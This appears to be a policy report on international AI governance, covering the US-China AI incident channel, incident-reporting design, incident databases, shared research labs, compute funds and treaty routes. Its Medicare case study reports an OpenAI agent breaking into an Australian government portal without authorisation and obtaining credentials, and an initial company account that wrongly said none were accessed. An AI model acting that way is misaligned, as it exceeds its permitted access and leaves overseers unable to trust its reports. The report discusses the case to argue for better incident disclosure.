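The first arrangement of this kind between governments for AI is much less detailed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the account published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers it in one item, under which the countries will hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

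ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced the American text beside the Chinese one. In the American text, the next exchange is due "by" November, and "SI", for "super intelligence", replaces "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use this term. China's ministry, however, kept "AI" throughout. The difference is probably only verbal, since Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI, but it could cause trouble if an American official decided that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

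The two governments also describe the dialogue differently. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's summary mentions neither subject. By 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for the talks.

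Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's account mentions neither this agreement nor the incident channel. The meeting added a general intention, but the two sides publicly announced no rules for how the channel would work. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

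Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar danger in a 1971 agreement that required each to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an AP report, states that the Chinese and American militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication. The two governments will have to decide which channel to use if an American company's agent is found in a Chinese military network.

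A channel for reporting emergencies also needs someone to answer it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before a crisis, which the dialogue could provide even if it achieved nothing else.

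### What an AI reporting rule would have to settle

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could matter for safety abroad | Two of four questions, or a listed disease | A "serious incident", undefined |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | "Swiftly", no number of hours |
| Recipient | The IAEA and states that may be affected | WHO | The other government |
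| Secrets | The sender can mark information confidential | WHO first tells other states in confidence | No published rule |
| Recipient's powers | Ask for more information | Ask for verification, warn others, declare an emergency | No published rule |

The health regulations are a better template for reporting AI incidents than the nuclear convention, because an event can qualify by being unusual and able to spread. The nuclear convention's trigger is based on damage, and a similar trigger for AI agents would miss most of what governments want to know, since the known break-ins have done little damage so far. An AI version of the health rules might use four criteria: whether a model acted without authorisation, whether it reached a system in another country, whether other copies could do the same and whether it caused serious harm. States would have to report any event that met two of them.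 They could also be required to report every theft of a frontier model, as they are with cases of smallpox, because nobody can recall the stolen copies. A rule this broad would bring in many trivial reports, and the receiving office would need enough technical staff to sort them.

The deadline could start from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if critical infrastructure has suffered serious disruption. One day should be enough to report just what happened, when and where, with the analysis to follow. But the deadline can only run from when the developer discovers the incident.

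A warning about an AI incident can reveal both a weakness in the victim's computer system and the abilities of the developer's model. Security researchers usually tell the owner of a faulty system first and publish later, often after 90 days. Rivals could limit the first notice to the affected system, the time and the traces to look for, so that the recipient could protect itself without learning how the model got in. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan similarly suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

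How a recipient may use incident reports affects whether it receives them. If prosecutors can use the notice itself as evidence, the developer's lawyers will want to review every word before it is sent. In American aviation, pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system within ten days usually avoid a penalty, but accidents, crimes and deliberate violations do not qualify. An AI treaty could similarly protect the notice while leaving the developer liable for what its model did.

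Reports should go to more than one foreign government. A link between the United States and China would leave out countries such as Australia and Kenya. A central office that received every report could also notice when the same kind of AI agent had broken into systems in several countries. The Paris Call's signatories have promised to work on early warnings, and they could begin with a shared list of contact points staffed day and night.

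AI incidents can be harder for other countries to detect than either precedent. Sweden could measure Soviet radiation, and doctors elsewhere would eventually have seen patients with COVID-19. But if an AI agent briefly breaks into a foreign server, the only obvious record may be in the developer's own logs.

### What incident databases can count

Several public databases already collect reports of AI incidents. At the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, volunteers and editors gather mostly news reports and group those about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and sort news articles. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. In 2025 it published a common reporting format with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that governments could compare cases.

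These databases are good for finding examples and spotting new types of harm, such as voice-cloning fraud, but much worse at showing whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, so incidents per user, a crude measure, almost halved. More journalists were also writing about AI. And editors may count a fraud campaign with a thousand victims as one incident or many, depending on how they group the reports.

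Databases built from news reports also miss incidents that nobody has made public. Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because airlines must report accidents and the number of flights is known. Calculating a similar rate for AI would need mandatory reporting and a measure of use, such as the number of hours agents had worked with internet access.

### The breach of an Australian government portal

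In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website. The incident can serve as a test case because Australia's parliament has published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI had asked the agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). When the agent could not find the figures, it broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The entry for the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog that relays The Guardian's reporting.

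| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office, AI Safety Institute and cyber coordinators | 92 |
| 24 September | The public | 97 |

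OpenAI had sent its email on 10 September to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News.

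Under a damage threshold, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach. As far as anyone knows, the agent reached no patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". The breach would have easily qualified under the four questions above, because the agent had no authorisation, the system was abroad and another copy could have done the same. California's 2025 law would probably not have covered it, because that law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California.

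If OpenAI had been under the deadlines of the health regulations, with 48 hours to assess the breach and another 24 to report it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Since a treaty would normally bind the United States and not OpenAI, this assumes an American law requiring the company to tell the US government, and US officials passing the report on at once. If the notice had gone to an office on duty around the clock, the prime minister's office could have known about five weeks earlier than it did. Services Australia could then have closed the security hole a month sooner, before anyone else found it. There is no sign that the delay caused further harm, so in this case earlier notice would only have reduced the risk.

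OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even after this wait, OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. It later said the model had obtained some, EconoTimes reported. A short notice in August followed by corrections, as the nuclear convention provides for, would have served Australia better. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for companies and governments to disclose such incidents.

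A duty to notify would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Australia's agencies had missed it too, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident in July led it to search its records of earlier runs. The health regulations address this problem by requiring states to maintain disease surveillance as well as report what they find. The equivalent for AI would be a duty on developers to monitor their agents while the agents are working. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved. If it had discovered the June breach within days, it might have done so before its agents reached Hugging Face.

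## How research, computing power and benefits could be shared

Inspections and incident reports would protect countries from AI that others have built. Many governments also want to help build AI, or at least to have the means to use it. The usual precedents are CERN, whose members jointly pay for a particle physics laboratory that none could afford alone, and Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for countries that would otherwise go without.

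### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and the organization had 25 members by mid-2025. Chatham House, a British think tank, says CERN's main function is to provide prohibitively expensive equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider. CERN has concentrated on basic science and left technical standards to others.

Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, explains its constitution in Microsoft's study of international institutions. Each member sends two delegates to the governing Council, typically an official and a scientist. The Council appoints a Director-General, who may not take instructions from any government. Admitting a member or approving a major project requires unanimity. Most other decisions need two-thirds of the votes, though delegates usually negotiate until everyone agrees.

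CERN's members pay in cash, in proportion to their average net national income over the previous three years, up to a maximum share of total contributions. CERN's whole budget is around €1.4 billion a year.

Governments also want some of the money back as contracts for their own companies. CERN divides each member's share of contracts by its share of the budget, so a country that pays 10% and wins 8% scores 0.8. If the lowest bidder for a contract comes from a country that scores at least 1, the two lowest bidders from countries below 1 may match the lowest price, provided their original bids were within 20% of that price. An AI laboratory could hardly do this, because most of its money would go on chips from one or two American companies.

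CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. During the Cold War, CERN kept up links with scientists in the Soviet bloc, and in the 1980s it welcomed many from China. But its openness has political limits. It ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

People use "CERN for AI" to describe proposed laboratories with different purposes. Some would study safety, some would build advanced AI for public use, and under a few proposals the laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to build it.

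### A joint laboratory for safety research

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose would include companies and civil society groups as well as governments. Its researchers would need to examine the companies' best models, and a leak could be dangerous. According to *International AI Institutions*, Ho and colleagues suggest dividing sensitive information among staff, controlling researchers' access to models and reviewing work internally. The project would therefore be less open than CERN.

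This is the cheapest version, because the laboratory would study frontier models without training its own. At $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 10,000 H100s all year would cost about $220 million, well under a fifth of CERN's budget. Companies would also have the least to lose by joining, and several already let government institutes test their models. But they could hold back their newest models, the ones most worth studying.

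Kaushik and Korda, cited in the same review, object that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while AI safety researchers disagree about what their goal is. This is a good argument against putting everyone to work on one plan, but a weaker one against a shared facility, because CERN does not impose one plan. Two teams there, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson with different detectors on the same collider and could check each other's results.

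### A public laboratory for advanced AI

Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, wants a laboratory whose members share data and knowledge freely. LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open data sets, has called for a public supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices.

The most detailed European plan is much larger. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a laboratory for trustworthy AI that would pursue several research approaches at once. They borrow from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme managers wide freedom to start and stop projects. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where they work, estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Spending each year would be seven or eight times CERN's annual budget. Members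 would also have to keep buying new chips, because AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas a collider serves physicists for decades.

Private spending is far higher. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, and planned to spend well over $500 billion in 2026. A public laboratory would not have to match this, because much of the equipment serves customers. Training one model costs far less. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, cost about $490 million. But it also estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of models it released. A public laboratory would have to pay for experiments as well as the final training run, because without them it would have no model worth training.

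Europe has started on a smaller scale. On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have committed over five years. The participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

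The computing time is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running without a break:

100,000,000 chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 11,400 chips

If these were H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, so EFAI could do one such run a year and have 31 million hours left for everything else. Newer chips would do more in each hour. The Centre for Future Generations thought a laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two processors, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Running all year, those units would supply 3.5 billion processor-hours, on processors faster than the H100.

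EFAI therefore cannot compete with the leading companies at training large language models. Its founders want it to look beyond such models, at research too slow to pay off for venture capital and too demanding for universities. This is a sensible use of €1 billion. The computing time is a harder problem, because the hours may come from machines in several countries, and a large training run works best in one place. Llewellyn Smith warns that ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, ran into technical problems and higher costs because members contributed components instead of cash. Chip-hours are easier to combine than reactor parts, but a laboratory with cash could choose its own machine. In February, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens had argued for a single research centre in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026)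 and warned against diluting the CERN model.

Openness is a bigger problem for AI than for particle physics. CERN can publish the mass of the Higgs boson without helping criminals, but a published method for training models with less compute would help everyone, including developers trying to stay below a treaty's compute threshold. Petropoulos and colleagues want several levels of security, with openness where it is responsible. The staff would need a rule for deciding what to withhold, and member governments would probably disagree about it.

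The two private partners that Élysée names are AMD, which makes chips, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl. Both have something to gain from a new European laboratory, whereas a leading AI developer that joined them would be helping to finance a competitor.

### A single laboratory with exclusive rights

The idea of one laboratory with a monopoly goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to own or control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Daniel Dewey has suggested a similar monopoly over hazardous AI development, though he admits it may be politically impossible. Andrea Miotti's version, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Everyone else would have to stop training models above a compute threshold, and MAGIC would share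 a breakthrough only after proving it safe.

Giving one laboratory a monopoly would end the race between developers. If a test gave a worrying result, the laboratory could stop for a year without losing its lead, which no company can do today. It might also need less money than current developers spend in total, because they duplicate one another's experiments.

But a monopoly would still need inspectors to check that nobody else was training large models. Anyone who stole MAGIC's best model would have a system that no other developer could match, and a laboratory with staff from many countries would be hard to protect from those countries' intelligence services. MAGIC would also have no rival laboratory to repeat its safety tests, whereas the two teams at CERN can repeat each other's work.

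States could start with a smaller group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a public-private partnership led by the United States and open to its allies. Such a partnership would be easier to negotiate and secure, but a laboratory without China would leave the main competition, between China and the United States, in place and might make it worse.

Companies have shown interest only on conditions that nobody has met. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every other major developer agreed to one. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and repeated his old hope that researchers would collaborate scientifically as human-level AI came close. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues that the biggest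 obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that fits corporate and national incentives. For the monopoly version, the plan would have to include what OpenAI's or Anthropic's investors receive when the company gives up its main product. Llewellyn Smith suggests that companies could join an AI organisation as observers or associates, but that status would be poor compensation for losing a main product.

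### Pooled purchasing: Gavi and COVAX

Gavi, the vaccine alliance founded in 2000, distributes a technology that already exists. Donors pledge several years of funding, and eligible countries estimate how many doses they need. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, then adds up the orders and invites manufacturers to bid. A manufacturer that can count on selling tens of millions of doses can build a larger factory and accept a lower price per dose. The countries pay part of the cost, and their share rises with national income until they pay all of it.

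The price of the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases, fell from over $3 a dose in the early 2000s to under $1 after a tender in 2016. Gavi's large and predictable orders helped attract new manufacturers, several of them in India, and the price fell partly because of them. By Gavi's own estimates, it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children and prevented over 18 million deaths.

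COVAX tried to do the same for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Gavi ran it with WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. They planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered around 900 million. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had enough cash to order. Then India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, restricted exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own outbreak. COVAX had delivered almost two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but many came after the worst waves had passed.

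Advanced AI chips in 2026 resemble COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 more than pentavalent vaccine. Demand exceeds supply, the largest technology companies reserve much of the output in advance, and the American government can block exports. A fund with $3 billion would have less than 1% of what four companies planned to spend in 2026, so its orders would be very unlikely to persuade a manufacturer to build a factory. It would do better to buy less scarce goods and services, such as older chips, training courses and access to existing models. A joint order from fifty governments could win a significant discount on these.

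### Computing power for countries that lack it

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Epoch AI put China's share at about 15% in 2025, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have few AI experts, unreliable electricity and internet connections, and usually no national strategy. Tier 1 countries have basic computing in their universities or government offices and run trials in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. The report proposes a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly to move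 a group of tier 0 countries to tier 1 within two to four years.

The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. Split equally among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million. If each country spent a third of that on chips at 2025 prices, it could buy roughly 350 H100s. These chips could run existing models for hospitals and ministries and adapt those models to local languages, but they would take 23 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

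A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). The fund did not yet exist in July 2026, when he was still about to present his recommendations for it, as The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share knowledge and training.

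Other promises are larger but less certain. An African summit in 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund. The UN report criticizes several such announcements for not identifying where the money will come from, and notes that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from any of them.

Donors are also cutting aid. The UN report offers the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model because it pays out grants as countries meet agreed targets. The fund needed $18 billion for 2026 to 2028, but all but one of its ten leading donors reduced their pledges, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026). By the end of March 2026, the fund had raised $12.65 billion. A government that gives to an AI fund from the same aid budget may be taking money from tuberculosis treatment, and many poor countries would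 not choose that.

The Secretary-General's report therefore considers new sources of money. One option is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, $2 trillion of transactions would raise $1 billion. The precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a health agency. But governments made passengers pay that charge, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time. Even after almost two decades, the airline charge has raised less than the AI fund's target.

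Another option is to copy Gavi's vaccine bonds. Donors sign binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank arranges the sale of bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the bonds' first five years. Borrowing against pledges suits vaccines because a child stays protected long after the injection. Donors who bought chips this way would still be paying ten years after the chips had become obsolete, so such bonds make more sense for power lines, buildings and university departments.

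The regional chip pools proposed at the November summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, would draw on governments, companies and philanthropies, Xinhua reported. Suppose ten Caribbean states have 50 chips each. A university that needs 200 chips for two weeks could not get them from its own government, but it could get them from a shared pool of 500. Pooling would also leave fewer chips idle between projects. The members would have to agree on who hosts the machines, who gets to use them first and whether one country's medical records may be processed in another. Renting from a cloud company avoids most of these negotiations and requires little money upfront, but the company or its government can cut off access.

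### Access in return for limits

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. Trevor Findlay, who wrote about the IAEA for the same Microsoft study, describes how the agency makes inspections easier for states to accept by helping them use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. He thinks such a bargain between rich and developing countries can decide whether a new regime succeeds.

Stafford and Trager apply this to AI. If one state is far ahead, those behind have little hope of catching up and may choose guaranteed access over an expensive race. The leader gives up some exclusivity in return for a secure lead. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". The bargain could work for Kenya or Chile, but it is least likely to hold where it matters most, with China, which is close enough to the United States to keep racing. The poorest countries have little to offer in exchange, since they could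 not build a frontier model anyway. The most useful partners would be states such as India or the United Arab Emirates, which could host very large data centres and might agree to register the chips and admit inspectors.

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that nuclear powers give nuclear material to an international agency, which became the IAEA, to distribute for peaceful use. This never happened on the scale he imagined, partly because the United States, and soon the Soviet Union, supplied their partners directly. An AI agency would have the same problem if countries could get chips from the United States or models from China on easier terms.

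The main objection to sharing access is that it spreads dangerous capability. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their Frontier AI Collaborative could likewise spread dangerous technology and still fail to help the people it was meant for. The size of the risk depends on what the recipient gets.

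| What a country receives | What it can do | What the supplier can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Carry out tasks and build services | Log use, refuse dangerous requests, cut off access |
| Time on a shared cluster | Train and adapt models | Check users and their jobs, stop a job |
| Chips | Train and run any model that fits | Refuse repairs and replacements |
| Model weights | Run and alter the model, remove its safeguards | Nothing, once someone has copied them |

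Access over the internet gives a government most of the practical benefits at the lowest risk, but it makes the government dependent on a foreign company, which many governments want to avoid. Regional pools are a reasonable compromise while they remain small. Ten countries pooling 350 H100s each would need more than two years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP today. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about ten days by 2030, so a pool's managers should start checking well before then what its users train.

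## How an international institution is founded

No parliament stands above states, so an international institution has only the powers that governments agree to give it. Governments can grant these powers by signing a treaty that creates an organisation, adopting a framework convention, passing a resolution in the UN General Assembly, starting a club of a few states that others join, or giving an existing agency a new task. They can set up an expert panel or a fund without a treaty, but inspectors need one to keep the right to enter a country's data centres after its government changes its mind.

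### Treaty organisations

States usually create a treaty organisation in five steps:

1. Governments negotiate a text, often in a small group first, and adopt it at a conference.
2. They sign it. A signature shows that a government means to join, but does not yet bind it to the treaty's main duties.
3. Each state ratifies the treaty under its own constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting have to agree.
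4. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The text sets the number and can require particular states to be among them.
5. The members elect a governing body, agree on a budget and hire staff.

The first attempt to control nuclear technology through such an organisation never got past the first step. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect all other atomic activities. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

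Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out controls afterwards. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on other countries. The commission approved the American version in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations, and the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never acted on them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan.

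President Eisenhower asked for much less when he spoke to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The agency he proposed, the future IAEA, would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy without requiring any state to disarm first. The United States drafted a statute with seven friendly states, most of which had uranium or nuclear expertise, and in 1956 brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. A conference of about 80 states adopted the text that October. The statute needed 18 ratifications, including three from a list of five states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada), so none of the five could block it alone. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, more than three and a half years after the speech.

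Advocates of AI institutions could cite the IAEA as a reason to start small, but a modest agency was possible in the 1950s because it did not restrain the arms race. The early IAEA mostly inspected only what states submitted to it. A general duty for states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. By then France and China had the bomb, and the two superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads.

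### Framework conventions

States can postpone the hardest questions by using a framework convention. They conclude it like any other treaty, and its regular conference of the parties can later negotiate protocols with specific obligations, which each state has to ratify separately.

The General Assembly opened negotiations on the UN climate convention in December 1990, shortly after the IPCC's first report. Governments adopted the text in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994, 90 days after the 50th ratification. The process took three years and three months. The convention required all parties to report their emissions. It also set industrialised countries the aim of returning to their 1990 levels, but the wording was too loose to enforce.

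Binding limits took far longer. The Kyoto Protocol, which states adopted in December 1997, set targets for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify, so the protocol could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004 and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. A second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, did not become legally binding until 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

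The Paris Agreement of December 2015 took less than 11 months to enter into force. Each party sets its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. Partly for that reason, President Obama could join without the Senate's approval. A similar framework convention for AI could probably produce a permanent conference and common reports within three or four years. A limit on training runs would belong in a protocol, which one state with a large share of the world's computing power could then delay, as Russia delayed the Kyoto Protocol.

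### General Assembly resolutions

The fastest route is a UN General Assembly resolution, which needs no ratification. A group of states circulates a draft, the members negotiate, and the Assembly adopts the resolution by vote or by consensus. If the new body needs UN money, the Assembly's budget committee must also consider the cost. The resolution can create a body and give it tasks, but it cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors or change its laws.

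The UN General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme in December 1972, six months after a conference in Stockholm recommended a new environmental body. The programme has never had the power to give governments orders, but it brought them together to negotiate the ozone treaties and helped to found the IPCC. A body without legal force can therefore still help governments agree on binding rules.

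The UN's two AI bodies took longer. Member states agreed on both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and settled the terms in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Dialogue launched on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. It first met in July 2026, 22 months after the Compact.

### Clubs and new mandates

Founding a club takes even less. A few governments agree on a text, each applies it through its own law, and later members accept the text as a condition of entry. FATF and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both grew this way. After India's nuclear test in May 1974, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and under what safeguards. The group had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978 and has 48 today, including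 China.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a useful precedent for AI because the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it from the start, despite being enemies, and because it controlled supplies, as a group of chip exporters could. Such a group can also stall. Its members did not meet as a group between 1978 and 1991, and resumed only after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. They admit new members by consensus, so a single state can keep an applicant out, as China has done with India since 2016.

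Governments can also give the work to an existing agency. If the agency's charter is broad enough, its governing body can take on the work by its own decision. The Chicago Convention of 1944 was not written with terrorism in mind, but it allowed ICAO's Council to set standards on any matter of air safety. In February 1970 a bomb brought down a Swissair flight and killed all 47 people on board. ICAO held an emergency assembly that June, and in March 1974 the Council adopted a new annex on security.

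Changing an institution's charter can take years, even when its members quickly agree on the change. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, ICAO's members adopted an amendment against the use of weapons on civil aircraft within eight months. But the amendment needed 102 ratifications and did not enter into force until October 1998. Having the IAEA inspect AI chips would also require an amendment, since its Statute covers atomic energy, and two-thirds of its members would have to ratify it.

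### Where the AI proposals stand

| Route | Historical case | Time it took | Closest AI counterpart in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | IAEA | 3 years 8 months, from speech to force | The institution in the Call for Control, if states choose a treaty |
| Framework convention | UN climate convention | 3 years 3 months, from start of talks to force | Singapore's suggestion; the Council of Europe's convention, awaiting ratifications |
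| General Assembly resolution | UN Environment Programme | 6 months, from conference to resolution | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
| Club | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Almost 4 years, from India's test to guidelines | Paris Call; evaluation network |
| New mandate | Aviation security at ICAO | 4 years, from bombing to annex | The OECD's monitoring of the G7 code |

The first two demands of the Call for Control, which Norway and Finland led, concern testing by companies and common standards among governments. The third asks UN members to consider founding a body in addition to the mechanisms they already have, but leaves its legal form open. According to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the body would write standards, make it possible to check compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last task is unusual. Somebody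 would have to define the thresholds, test models against them and have the authority to call a meeting that the developer's own government might not want.

The number of supporters has grown, though counts differ a little:

- On 21 September 2026, the statement had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, as President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) and the published list show. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.
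- A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries and the Commission, probably because Finland's two leaders counted twice.
- By 25 September there were 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).
- By 2 November there were about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

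Six countries joined in the first four days and about four in the next five weeks. The thirty countries make up less than a sixth of the UN's membership, so they would need many more votes to pass a contested resolution. They include South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which makes it harder to dismiss the Call as a European project.

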